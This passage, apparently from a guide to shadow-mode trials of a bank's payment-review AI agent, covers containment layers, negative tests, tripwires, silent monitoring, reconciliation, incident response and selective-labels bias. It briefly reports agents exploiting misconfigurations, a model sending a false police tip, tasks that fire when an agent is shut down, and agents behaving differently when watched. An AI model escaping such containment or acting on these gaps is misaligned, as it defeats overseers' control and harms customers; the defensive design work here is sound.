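GitHub has a partial second barrier. If a type of write has its own login token, the specification forbids issuing that token when the write only ever runs in staged mode. But the write then uses another configured token or the one it shares with other types, so code that ignores staged mode may still be able to write.

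A failure at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, shows how a flag can go wrong, although it involved conventional trading software with no AI or shadow mode. The details come from a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock market. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

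In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg, so the flag would have only its new meaning. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the technician's work.

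On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million and later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

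Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. During the failure, Knight made things worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then ran Power Peg as well.

A shadow flag could fail in the same way. Suppose the bank runs the agent on eight machines with the setting `mode=shadow`, but one machine has a build written before that setting existed. That build ignores the setting and sends real requests to block cards. An engineer who checks the setting will find it correct on all eight machines.

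The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control at the last point before orders left for the market. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, for example, would have revealed the fault. The bank's equivalent control is the card system's refusal, which works whichever build the agent runs. The bank should also omit the code that carries out actions from the shadow build, so that no flag can turn it on. To stop a faulty trial, it should cut off the payment feed and revoke the agent's credentials rather than reinstall an earlier version, which could bring back an old fault.

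### Hiding outputs from staff

An analyst who sees the agent's proposals can carry them out herself, so the bank has to treat staff as an execution channel.

Hospitals deal with this by blinding, or hiding predictions from the people who make the decisions, as the Toronto kidney trial did. Blinding also protected that trial's results, because Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if it was operated on. If a surgeon had seen a high score and operated on a borderline case because of it, the operation would have made the score look correct.

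The agent's output can still influence analysts after they lose access to the log. An engineer on the project may mention a striking case over lunch, and an analyst who helps with the trial may remember a proposal when the same customer calls. Analysts who hear that the agent finds more fraud at petrol stations than they do may start holding more payments there. The bank should keep summary figures from analysts until the trial ends, and nobody should both handle live payments and review the agent's output.

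The selection of cases for review can reveal the agent's proposals even when the proposals themselves are hidden. If reviewers receive only payments that the agent proposed blocking, they know its proposal for each one before they start. Including payments that the agent proposed approving prevents this and also lets reviewers find fraud that the agent missed.

### When a hidden output suggests urgent danger

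Suppose a customer adds a note to a transfer saying that a man is standing beside her and making her send the money. The agent reads the note, proposes stopping the payment and marks the case as an emergency. If the live fraud system doesn't read such notes, strict blinding means nobody helps her.

The argument for strict blinding is that nobody yet knows whether the shadow system works well. The first version of the Toronto model flagged every kidney, so passing on its warnings would have alarmed every family. Delay also did less harm there because these children are usually scanned every three to six months for several years, while a stolen payment at the bank can be gone in minutes.

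But the customer's note is evidence of danger whether or not the agent is reliable. The bank can act on the note without giving any weight to the agent's opinion, and it should settle how before the trial starts:

1. Define an emergency narrowly, for example as a threat to someone's safety or the likely loss of most of a customer's savings.
2. Send matching records at once to a duty reviewer who doesn't decide live payments.
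3. Have the reviewer read the original evidence. If it is convincing, she passes it to the live fraud team through the normal channel, without the agent's recommendation.
4. Mark the case as revealed and leave it out of the comparison between the agent and the analysts, but keep the original record.

The agent's outputs can also take effect through the duty reviewer. A fraudster could write a false emergency into a payment note to get someone else's card blocked, so the reviewer has to verify the danger before anyone acts. The definition of an emergency also has to be narrow enough for the reviewer to keep up with the cases. If the agent sees 200,000 payments a day and marks one in 10,000 as an emergency, the reviewer has 20 cases a day to read. If it marks one in 100, she has 2,000, and a real emergency could wait for hours.

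If the reviewer keeps finding real emergencies, the live process has a gap. The bank should close it by sending such notes straight to trained staff, because customers' safety shouldn't depend on an experiment that may stop next month.

### Switching to live operation

By the end of the trial, the log may contain thousands of proposed actions, such as blocks, emails and case notes, and the bank must never carry them out. A block that made sense in November could stop an honest customer's replacement card in January, and an email about it would wrongly alarm the customer. If the live system dealt with the fraud at the time, replaying the logged action would duplicate that response.

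The log could be replayed by accident, especially if the live agent uses the same kind of queue as the trial. Knight had a similar accident in October 2011, ten months before its larger failure. After a weekend exercise with test data, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data to produce automatic price quotes on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC.

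The bank should therefore start live operation with a new, empty queue and move the trial's records to an archive that no live system can read. The archived records should have no field that the card system would accept as a valid request. Each live request should also carry an expiry time that the card system checks, so that an old request does nothing if someone sends it by mistake.

The two systems also must not both act on the same case. A second block on a card changes nothing, but a second refund of the same payment makes the bank pay twice. If one system blocks a card while the other approves its next payment, the result depends on which request arrives first. Giving each action a unique number lets the card system ignore repeats, which prevents the double refund but not the conflict between blocking and approving.

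Each case therefore needs one owner. The bank can pick a payment number as the dividing line, say 5,000,000. The old system keeps every payment up to that number, including those on hold, and the agent takes every later one. A clock time would be less reliable, because machines' clocks differ slightly and a payment can arrive just before the cutoff and finish after it. The card system should accept an action on a payment only from that payment's owner. Because one card can have payments on both sides of the line, the bank also needs a rule for who may block or unblock the card itself.

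Stub replies become dangerous if the bank grants the agent's permissions one at a time. Suppose the bank starts with case notes, so the agent can write real notes while its card blocks still go to a stub that reports success. The agent will write "card blocked" in the case file when the card still works, and an analyst may rely on that note. Once any permission is live, the remaining stubs should return an accurate status, such as "block requested, awaiting approval".

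After the switch, the bank may want to keep the old fraud system running in shadow mode, to compare it with the agent and switch back if the agent does badly. The old system then needs the same isolation that the agent had. Isolating it may be harder, because engineers built it to act and, over many years, may have given it credentials and network routes that nobody has listed.

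## Testing and monitoring the restriction

If a firewall rule names the wrong network, or a block on database writes misses one table, the payment-review agent will still run normally, and the bank may not notice the mistake for months, as happened with Anthropic's test machines. The bank therefore has to try to get around the restriction before the trial starts, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

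The tests go in this order:

1. Analyse the permissions and network rules with an automated tool.
2. Attempt each forbidden action under the agent's own account, against harmless targets.
3. Disable one layer of protection at a time in a safe copy, and check that the next layer holds.
4. Repeat the tests after every change of model, tool, permission or network.

The analysis comes first because it can find a missing rule before a tester sends a real request through the gap.

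### Analysing the rules

An administrator who reads access rules one by one can easily miss what they allow in combination. Automated policy analysis translates all the rules that affect an account into logical formulas. A program called a solver then uses the formulas to search for a request that the rules allow but the bank wants to forbid.

Suppose the bank asks the solver whether `payment-agent-2` can change any record on a live system. If it can, the solver returns an example, such as an update to a table created last month for archived case notes. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the result covers every request under those rules, including ones no tester would think of. Amazon's cloud has tools like this for permissions and network paths.

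The bank should ask one such question for each channel in its inventory. It should also ask about indirect routes, including which programs the agent can call and what those programs' accounts can write. It would then find any confused deputy, such as a summary service with permission to save to case files.

The analysis covers only the rules as written. It can't detect that the installed network software ignores a Kubernetes policy, or that an office mail relay accepts messages without a login. Someone has to try the forbidden action to find faults like these.

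### Negative tests

A negative test attempts a forbidden action and passes only if a control blocks it. The tester should run it under the agent's account and on the agent's machine, because an engineer's laptop has different permissions and network routes. A short script should send the requests, because a model asked to misbehave might decline, which would leave the controls untested.

Each test needs a harmless target, because the action will take effect if the control is missing. Most targets must be in the live systems, since a copy may have different rules.

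| Attempt | Harmless target | Refusal that counts | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the card system directly to block a card | A test card that belongs to nobody | The firewall logs a dropped connection | The card system is down |
| Send email through the office relay | A mailbox that only testers read | The firewall logs a dropped connection | A spam filter deletes the message |
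| Change a row in the card-history replica | The test card's row | The database rejects the write | The query times out |
| Read another card's history | A second test card with known payments | The query returns no payments | The second card has no payments yet |
| Ask the model provider to search the web | A made-up phrase | The gateway logs a rejected request | The provider's search is unavailable |
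| Open an outside web page | A page the bank owns | The firewall logs the refusal, and the page's log shows no visit | The page is offline |

Some channels never reject a request, so the tester has to look for the request's effect. To test the feature store, the bank can make three payments with the test card and check that the live counter reads three, not six. To test the log, the tester can add a proposal that names an invented merchant, wait for the nightly jobs to run, and search the data warehouse and the training data for that name. The tester should also confirm that an ordinary analyst's account can't open the agent's proposals.

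### Tracing a refusal to its cause

Suppose the firewall rule is missing, and a tester runs the card-blocking test on a Sunday while the card system is down for maintenance. The request gets past the firewall and fails only because the server is off, but the script records a pass. When the server comes back on Monday, requests can get through.

An expired credential, a misspelled address or a missing field can produce the same false pass. The tester can rule these out with a few checks:

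- The agent's account reads the test card's history from the replica, which shows that its credential works.
- The log of the control that should refuse the request has an entry with the right time, account or machine, destination and rule.
- The test card is still active afterwards.
- A second account, which does have permission to block cards, sends the same request from the live side and succeeds. This shows that the card system was running and the request was well formed.

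The script should record "unknown" if any check fails, and the bank should treat "unknown" as a failed test.

### Disabling one layer at a time

On the live network, the firewall drops the agent's request before the card system receives it. A successful test there therefore doesn't check the account's permissions, which could be wrong for months without any effect. If an engineer then opened the firewall for an unrelated reason, the agent could block cards.

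To test the inner layers, the bank builds a copy with the same configuration files and software versions, invented customers, and no route to any live system. The tester opens the copy's firewall and resends the block request, which the card system should now refuse. Next, the tester grants the account permission to block cards, and the explicit denial should override the grant. Finally, the tester removes the denial and closes the firewall, and the firewall should then stop the request by itself.

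Using the wrong credential can cause a false pass. Each of the agent's credentials names one card, so a tester who tries to block the test card with a credential for card 7731 will get a refusal because the credential is for a different card, even if the rule against writes is missing.

Lu recommends a similar arrangement, called nested containment, for evaluations in which testers relax some safeguards. An outer boundary stays in place throughout, so an action that gets past the relaxed safeguards still can't reach a real system.

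Layers also differ in how hard they are to get around. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale published in March 2026 that rates this difficulty from 0 to 4. A program can ignore a control that scores 1, such as a setting that asks it to use a gateway. A control that scores 2 binds the program, but an operator could reconfigure it. The operating system's core enforces a control that scores 3, and nobody can undo it once it is applied. A score of 4 is for structural protection.

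Two controls may also fail together. If the bank generates both the firewall rules and the account's permissions from one file containing `mode=shadow`, one wrong edit could remove both. The tester should make that edit in the safe copy and check whether anything still blocks the request.

### Repeating the tests

Lu would require new checks whenever someone changes the relevant configuration. A new tool adds a channel, and a new permission or network route can reopen an old one. The bank should also repeat the scripted tests when only the model changes, even though those tests don't involve the model. One reason is that a model update often comes with other changes, such as a new address or new built-in tools at the provider. Another is that the scripts cover only the channels in the inventory, and a new model may try others.

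*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), US government guidance from NIST (the national standards institute), NSA and CISA, addresses this second risk. "Super intelligence" is the government's current term for AI. The document sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It tells organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. It recommends red-teaming the controls before use, which means having people and AI systems attack them as an adversary would. AI systems should do this only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. At the bank, people can therefore probe the live boundary, but an AI attacker should work only in the safe copy.

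The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. A payment-review agent does short tasks, but the practices on access, testing and monitoring still suit it. The practices on protecting copies of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) matter little to a bank that rents its model.

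The bank won't know about every change, and agents can also change while they run. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports a security vendor's warning that an agent may pick up a new skill or connection partway through a job. The bank should keep the agent's tools the same for the whole trial and run the scripted tests every night, even if no one has reported a change.

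### Watching the trial while it runs

Between tests, the bank needs an alarm to detect when the agent gets past a limit. It can use a tripwire, which is an object that only a system outside its limits would touch. For example, the bank could create a decoy account, put its password in an invented customer's case note, and have the live system raise an alarm if anyone tries to log in with it. Reading the note doesn't set off the alarm, because the agent is allowed to read it. Other possible tripwires are an unused database on the live network and a card number that the bank has never issued.

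Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that all 59 test runs of ARTEX, an attack framework, touched a decoy set up as a tripwire, most of them within five minutes. Tracebit sells these decoys, and with only 59 runs, they could still miss about one run in 20. The bigger limitation is that attackers tend to find decoys because they search for passwords and databases, while an agent that sends one email by mistake may never go near one.

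Refused requests are another good source of alarms. Ordinary software produces many harmless refusals, so security teams often ignore them. In this trial, refusals should be rare because proposed actions go to the interception point. The bank can therefore send an alert for each one.

A day without alerts may also mean that the monitor has stopped. Open Security Architecture, a library of security designs, warns that a sudden drop in alerts may come from a broken data feed. The bank can check for this with a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the monitor is running. Because the monitor could be running without receiving any data, a better check is to have a test program attempt a forbidden action every ten minutes and a separate system confirm that the alert arrives. At 50,000 payments a day, the agent would handle about 350 payments between tests, and a failure could go unnoticed during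 that time. If the alert doesn't arrive, the trial should stop. The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies also want shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering.

The agent should not learn what the monitor finds. In what Lu calls silent monitoring, the monitor collects tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It doesn't question the agent, change its inputs or write to storage the agent can read, because an agent that notices the monitoring may behave differently. Since the findings can't be used to correct the agent's behaviour, other controls have to stop unsafe actions. Lu would let some unsafe behaviour continue inside a contained environment so that evaluators can see what happens next, but the bank shouldn't do this with real customers' data.

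The monitor needs more than the agent's own log, because if a tool starts another program, the log may not record it. According to Help Net Security, Sysdig found that an operating system runs about seven processes for every action an agent logs. That figure is early and comes from a company that sells this kind of monitoring, and most of those processes are probably routine.

#### How far to rely on AI monitors

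The president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress that leading AI companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The US agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. According to National Law Review, they also advise treating a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor.

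The bank has an easier task than those companies because its main rule is that the agent's account must never change anything on a live system. Checking that rule takes no judgement, so an ordinary program can do it. An AI monitor could help by reading the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent is looking for a way round a control, but no safeguard should depend on the monitor.

The bank has to stage an intrusion to test whatever monitor it uses. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two organisations that asked CISA to attack them. At one, the attackers took over several workstations and spread to other systems without the security team flagging anything. The other organisation's team caught and isolated the first attempt. Both had security staff watching for intrusions, and only the exercise showed how different their defences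 were.

### Reconciling outside records with the live log

A monitor can miss an action that takes an unknown route, but an email or a card block still leaves a record in the system that carried it out. Reconciliation compares those records with the live system's log to find actions that the live system didn't take. TechInformed reports that in May the six national agencies similarly advised organisations to use several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

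Suppose the email provider reports 9,412 messages for Tuesday, and the live log lists 9,409. Three messages need explaining, so an engineer matches the two lists one message at a time:

- The live system sent one message, received no confirmation and sent it again. Its log has one entry, and the provider counted two messages.
- The live system logged another message a second before midnight on Monday, and the provider received it a second after.
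- The last message tells a customer that the bank has blocked her card. The live log has no entry for it.

The provider's record shows which key authorised the message and which machine sent it. If the key belongs to the live fraud system but the machine is in the shadow segment, the agent has obtained a live credential. If both belong to the live system, a live program probably sent the message and failed to log it. The bank should pause the trial until it knows which of these happened.

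The bank has to match individual messages every day, even when the totals agree. If the agent sends two emails on a day when two of the live system's messages never reach the email provider, both lists have the same length. The bank can match card blocks and case notes in the same way. The language-model provider's usage records are also worth comparing with the gateway's log, because requests missing from the log would suggest that someone else has the bank's key.

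TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, argues for relying on the receiving system's log because the agent doesn't write it. The article criticises the US guidance for asking operators to monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but not accounts and access tokens. Mitiga sells security services, but the criticism applies well here because the provider's record of the key would identify the sender.

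The bank also has to keep these records long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered or reported late. According to the same article, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Many companies delete such logs after 90 days, which would have left investigators 18 days to retrieve them in the first case and six in the second.

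### Responding to a violation

The bank should decide before the trial which events will stop it. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's controls. Actions caused by hostile text don't count, because the agencies treat an attacker's message as an instruction. That definition helps show whether the model itself went wrong, but it is too narrow for a shadow trial. The bank should stop the trial after any outside effect, whatever the cause, because a customer whose card stops working has the same problem whether it was caused by the model, a merchant's hidden message or an engineer's typing error.

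The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A block request that bypassed the interception point and was then refused by the card system would probably qualify. The bank should pause the agent while an engineer finds out how the request bypassed the interception point.

Stopping the agent's program may not stop everything it started. Lu gives the example of a task that starts when a program stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so shutting down the agent triggers the task. Operators need a record of the agent's scheduled and delegated work, and have to disable any such task before they stop the agent. A separate check should then confirm that no related process is running, no task is pending and no access remains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* describes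 an incident at AISI in which monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team contained the incident within an hour.

The bank should revoke the agent's credentials at the same time, along with any others the agent may have seen. Participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can act through several connected services (Executive Gov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*).

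Next, the bank should preserve the evidence before anyone repairs or rebuilds a machine. Disconnecting the machine and copying its memory and disk preserves more than switching it off. The bank should also keep the prompts, the model version, every tool call and the rejected requests. Engineers can often reproduce a fault in conventional software by giving it the same input, but Executive Gov notes that an AI system may respond differently the next time, so the original record may be the only good evidence.

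Engineers then trace the action back from its effect. For the unexplained email, they would go from the provider's record to the key, the machine, the tool call and the input that led to it. They should search for other messages sent with the same key and check any other agent with the same setup. The bank should also tell the customer that the email was wrong.

Before a restart, the bank rebuilds the system from a version it has checked, corrects the fault and runs all the tests again. National Law Review lists a further step from the US guidance, replaying the incident to verify that the new controls would have caught it. The bank should run this replay in the safe copy. A senior manager, not the project team, should decide whether to resume.

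### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent reviews 10,000 payments and the monitors find no violation. If each case independently has a chance *p* of causing a violation, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000 and lower for any larger *p*, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3 in 10,000. Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives a close approximation of this bound.

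At 50,000 payments a day, the bound allows up to 15 violations a day. Lowering it to one a day takes 150,000 cases without a violation, or three days at full volume. Lowering it to one a year takes three years without a violation, longer than almost any trial. The calculation also assumes that the monitors catch every violation. If they catch only half, the first bound doubles from 15 to 30 a day.

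The weakest assumption is that the payments are independent. If the main danger is hostile text in merchants' descriptions, and the 10,000 payments went to 100 merchants that each reused a single description, then the trial has only 100 independent cases and the upper bound is about 3%.

Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their inputs. An attacker who finds wording that works, as the GitLost researchers did, can reuse it many times. Ten thousand ordinary payments provide almost no evidence of how often that wording would work. The agent may also adapt. Lu points out that an agent whose first approach fails can plan again, try another tool or write a new one within a single run. Later attempts therefore depend on earlier ones, and each one gives the agent another chance to find a gap.

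#### How many records to read

Reading a random sample of records is a poor way to find rare violations. Anthropic's first review found 6 affected runs among 141,006. If reviewers had read 5,000 of those runs at random, each affected run would have had a 96.5% chance of being left out, and the chance of missing all six would have been about 80%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have needed to read about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the total.

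Software can check every record for something specific, such as a connection to an unlisted address, and people can then read the matches. The bank should also have people read a random sample of the remaining records, because Anthropic's automated search missed a set of transcripts. A sample can still miss violations. If reviewers read 500 of about 141,000 unmatched records and find none, up to about 840 violations could remain at the 95% confidence level.

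A negative test, which attempts a forbidden action to confirm that it fails, is a much more efficient way to check whether a boundary exists than reviewing past runs. Most of the runs in Anthropic's review showed no sign of trouble because the models had no reason to attack anything outside the exercise, or didn't succeed. One scripted attempt to reach the internet from an affected machine would have tested the connection directly.

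### Who should run the checks

The project team knows the system best and should help list the channels. But it also wants the trial to go ahead, so the security team should write and run the tests, and someone outside both teams should review the results. Lu proposes an independent verifier that judges each control against fixed criteria. Neither the agent nor the software being checked can change the criteria or the records. The verifier also lists what it could not resolve, and its approval covers only the conditions it checked. Lu presents only a design and does not test how many faults the verifier would find.

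NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using outside auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports criticism that leading AI companies rely too heavily on a few small research organisations for safety testing and should also use established security firms. The bank needs an independent reviewer who can test banking systems and networks as well as AI agents.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, suggest that outside evaluators test specific claims about a company's monitors. Among these are claims that the monitors cover every place where the agents run, that they would detect an agent acting outside its limits, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. This is a proposal from evaluators who have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Specific claims are useful because they can turn out to be false, whereas "the agent is isolated" is too vague to test.

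For the payment-review agent, the reviewer should ask for:

- the channel inventory, the name of the person responsible for the agent, and the dates of every change to its model, tools, permissions and network;
- the permissions and firewall rules actually in force, exported from the running systems;
- the result of each negative test, with the matching entry from the log of the control that refused it;
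- the results of disabling each layer in the safe copy;
- every refused request during the trial, with its explanation;
- the heartbeat record, including any gaps and what the bank did about them;
- reconciliations for days that the reviewer picks, using records that come straight from the email provider and the card system.

Infosecurity Magazine also suggests recording each authorisation decision, including the version of the policy that applied at the time. Without the version, a reviewer could miss a flaw in the policy that someone has since corrected.

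The reviewer should also run at least one test without warning the project team. For example, the reviewer could send a message from the agent's machine to an outside address and time how long the bank takes to notice, stop the agent and identify the machine.

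## Why the recorded outcomes can mislead

Suppose every test passes and the payment-review agent runs for three months without changing anything outside its own storage. The bank now has a log of what the agent would have done, and it wants to know whether the agent reviews payments better than the existing fraud system. It can compare the agent's proposals with what happened afterwards only for payments that the existing system let through, because the other payments have no outcome to compare.

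### Selective labels

Let *X* be everything the bank records about a payment, *Y* the outcome (1 if the payment is fraudulent, 0 if it is honest) and *D* the live decision (1 if the fraud system releases the payment, 0 if it blocks it). When *D* = 1, a defrauded customer eventually complains, so the bank learns *Y*. When *D* = 0, the bank usually can't tell whether it stopped a thief or an honest customer. The bank can therefore use its logs to estimate P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of fraud among released payments with data *X*. But to judge the agent, it needs P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of fraud among all payments with data *X*.

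Outcomes are called selective labels when they are known only for cases that were decided a certain way. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases him.

Medical statisticians had described the same problem decades earlier as verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example. A hospital scans 500 patients for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers (91%) and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people (58%). But if the biopsied patients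 were typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 and 50 of the 400 had cancer. In that case, the scan caught only 57% of all cancers and cleared 91% of all healthy people, so the figures from biopsied patients make it look better at catching cancer than at clearing healthy people when the opposite is true.

P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1) equals P(*Y* | *X*) under two conditions. First, among payments with the same recorded data, the live decision must be unrelated to whether the payment is fraudulent. This is true if the live system decides at random or uses only the recorded data. Second, every kind of payment must have some chance of release, or some kinds will have no outcomes to learn from.

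The bank's fraud system breaks both conditions, in different places. Its fixed rules satisfy the first because they use only recorded data, but a rule that blocks every payment to a certain merchant leaves no outcomes for that merchant. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that the second condition is rarely reasonable in such settings, because the cases people find easiest to reject never get an outcome. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so a model's predictions for cases like this are extrapolation.

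The analysts do release some payments of most kinds, but the bank doesn't record why. Suppose 100 held payments have identical data and 30 of them are frauds. The analysts phone each customer and, based on what they hear, block 24 of the frauds and 6 of the honest payments. Of the 70 payments they release, 6 are frauds, so P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1) is about 9% while P(*Y* | *X*) is 30%. An agent that gave each of these payments a 30% chance of fraud would be exactly right, but its estimate would look far too high when compared with the logs.

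*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded reasons makes evaluations misleading. Where there are such reasons, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for some measures of performance, and it needs both conditions above to give a single figure.

Even if both conditions hold, the bank can't simply average over the released payments. Risky-looking payments make up a smaller share of them than of the full set, so the average reflects an easier job than the agent would have.

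### Two systems with identical logs

Suppose the bank runs two agents, A and B, in shadow mode on the same 10,000 payments. The live system releases 9,000, 90 of which turn out to be frauds, and blocks 1,000, 400 of which are frauds that nobody ever confirms. Recall is the share of frauds that a system flags, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds.

| | System A | System B |
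|---|---|---|
| Released payments flagged | 150, including 60 frauds | 150, including 60 frauds |
| Recall according to the logs | 67% | 67% |
| Precision according to the logs | 40% | 40% |
| Blocked payments flagged | 500, including 300 frauds | 100, including 40 frauds |
| True recall | 73% | 20% |
| True precision | 55% | 40% |

The bank can see only the first three rows in full. It also knows how many blocked payments each system flagged, but not how many of those were frauds, so it can't tell whether A is better at spotting fraud or just flags payments more readily. If B took over, it would release 900 of the payments that the fraud system now blocks, including 360 frauds. A would release 500, including 100 frauds. A longer trial wouldn't help, because with ten times as many payments the two systems would still show the same 67% and 40%.

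Databases commonly store unobserved outcomes as 0, which makes the problem worse. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, the recorded label is the true label multiplied by 1 if someone observed it and by 0 if nobody did, so an unseen fraud looks the same as an honest payment. A bank's database might have a "fraud reported" column that contains 0 for every blocked payment. An engineer who calculated precision from the whole table would find 60 frauds among A's 650 flags (9%) and 60 among B's 250 (24%), and would choose B, the worse system.

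The gap affects only some kinds of disagreement. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a microlending company whose loan officers had made all the past decisions. Where the model was stricter than the officers, the repayment data showed whether it was right. Where it would have approved a loan that an officer refused, there was no repayment data. Similarly, the bank can check the agent's decisions where it would block more than the current system does, but not where it would release more. If the bank wants the agent mainly because the current system blocks too many honest customers, the logs lack the outcomes it most needs to judge the agent.

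De-Arteaga and colleagues produced a similar blind spot with data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the county learns whether a child ended up in care only for those calls. The researchers built a partly artificial version of the data in which staff were right about the calls they confidently dismissed. They trained one model on investigated calls alone and another that also treated confidently dismissed calls as safe. The two performed about equally well on investigated calls, and the first did worse only when the test set included dismissed calls. The two models hardly differed on the real data, probably because staff dismissed few calls with high confidence.

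### When selection reverses a ranking

In the A and B example, selection hides a difference between two systems. It can also make a model rank people in the wrong order, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They studied models that predict acute coronary syndrome from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and includes heart attacks. Doctors confirm it by catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the arteries, but only in patients they already suspect have it.

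Some forms of the disease don't show up on an ECG. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, 1,000 have an abnormal one, and 50 in each group have one of these hidden forms. A normal ECG gives doctors little reason to test, so in that group they test mostly patients with other warning signs, such as worrying symptoms. They test 40 of the 50 with hidden disease and 50 of the other 950. An abnormal ECG is reason enough to test, so in that group they test 45 of the 50 with hidden disease and 755 of the other 950.

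Among tested patients, hidden disease then affects 40 of 90 people with a normal ECG (44%) but 45 of 800 with an abnormal one (6%). A model trained on these patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of hidden disease, although ECG results are unrelated to hidden disease across all patients. Among untested patients, the pattern is reversed, and hidden disease affects 10 of 910 people with a normal ECG (1%) and 5 of 200 with an abnormal one (2.5%).

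Schubert and colleagues first simulated this, calculating the ideal risk scores directly to rule out poor training as a cause. With 70% of cases hidden, they moved the testing policy in steps from random to fully targeted. The scores' AUC among untested patients fell below 0.5, worse than guessing, about 60% of the way through, and reached 0.38 when testing was fully targeted. With fully targeted testing, the AUC fell below 0.5 once about 35–40% of cases were hidden. A score trained only on the detectable disease stayed useful throughout.

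They then took records from an emergency department and trained three existing ECG models on patients who had a catheterisation within ten days (2,437 visits). The models predicted whether the patient would receive a stent or bypass surgery, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers also checked the same models against serious heart events in the next 30 days among patients who had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test (65,854 visits). The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

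In a second experiment, they trained a separate model for each type of the disease on about 14,400 ECGs from patients at a hospital in Chongqing, all of whom had had the invasive test. They then applied the models to the untested emergency patients. A model for heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. The rate of serious events rose from 2.7% in the tenth of patients with its lowest scores to 30.5% in the tenth with its highest. A model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310, and the rate fell from 34.3% in the tenth with its lowest scores to 5.7% in the tenth with its highest.

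The simulation is clearer evidence for the mechanism than the hospital data. There, the researchers changed both the patients and the outcome, which went from surgery or a stent to any serious heart event, so some of the drop may come from the new outcome. The explanation also fits one result less well, because a model for a type of heart attack that can leave the ECG normal still had an AUC of 0.680. But the reversal appeared in all three models trained on catheterised patients, and for deaths as well as serious events.

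At the bank, selection biases the records in the other direction, because the bank learns the outcomes of payments it released. When an analyst released a risky-looking payment, the customer had often given a good explanation over the phone. If engineers tune the agent on released payments, it may learn that risky-looking payments are safe even when nobody has phoned the customer.

### When the live system changes the outcome

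Even if a shadow trial has an outcome for every case, its assessment of the system can be wrong, because the live decisions may have changed those outcomes. This happened in a trial that Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) describe in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*.

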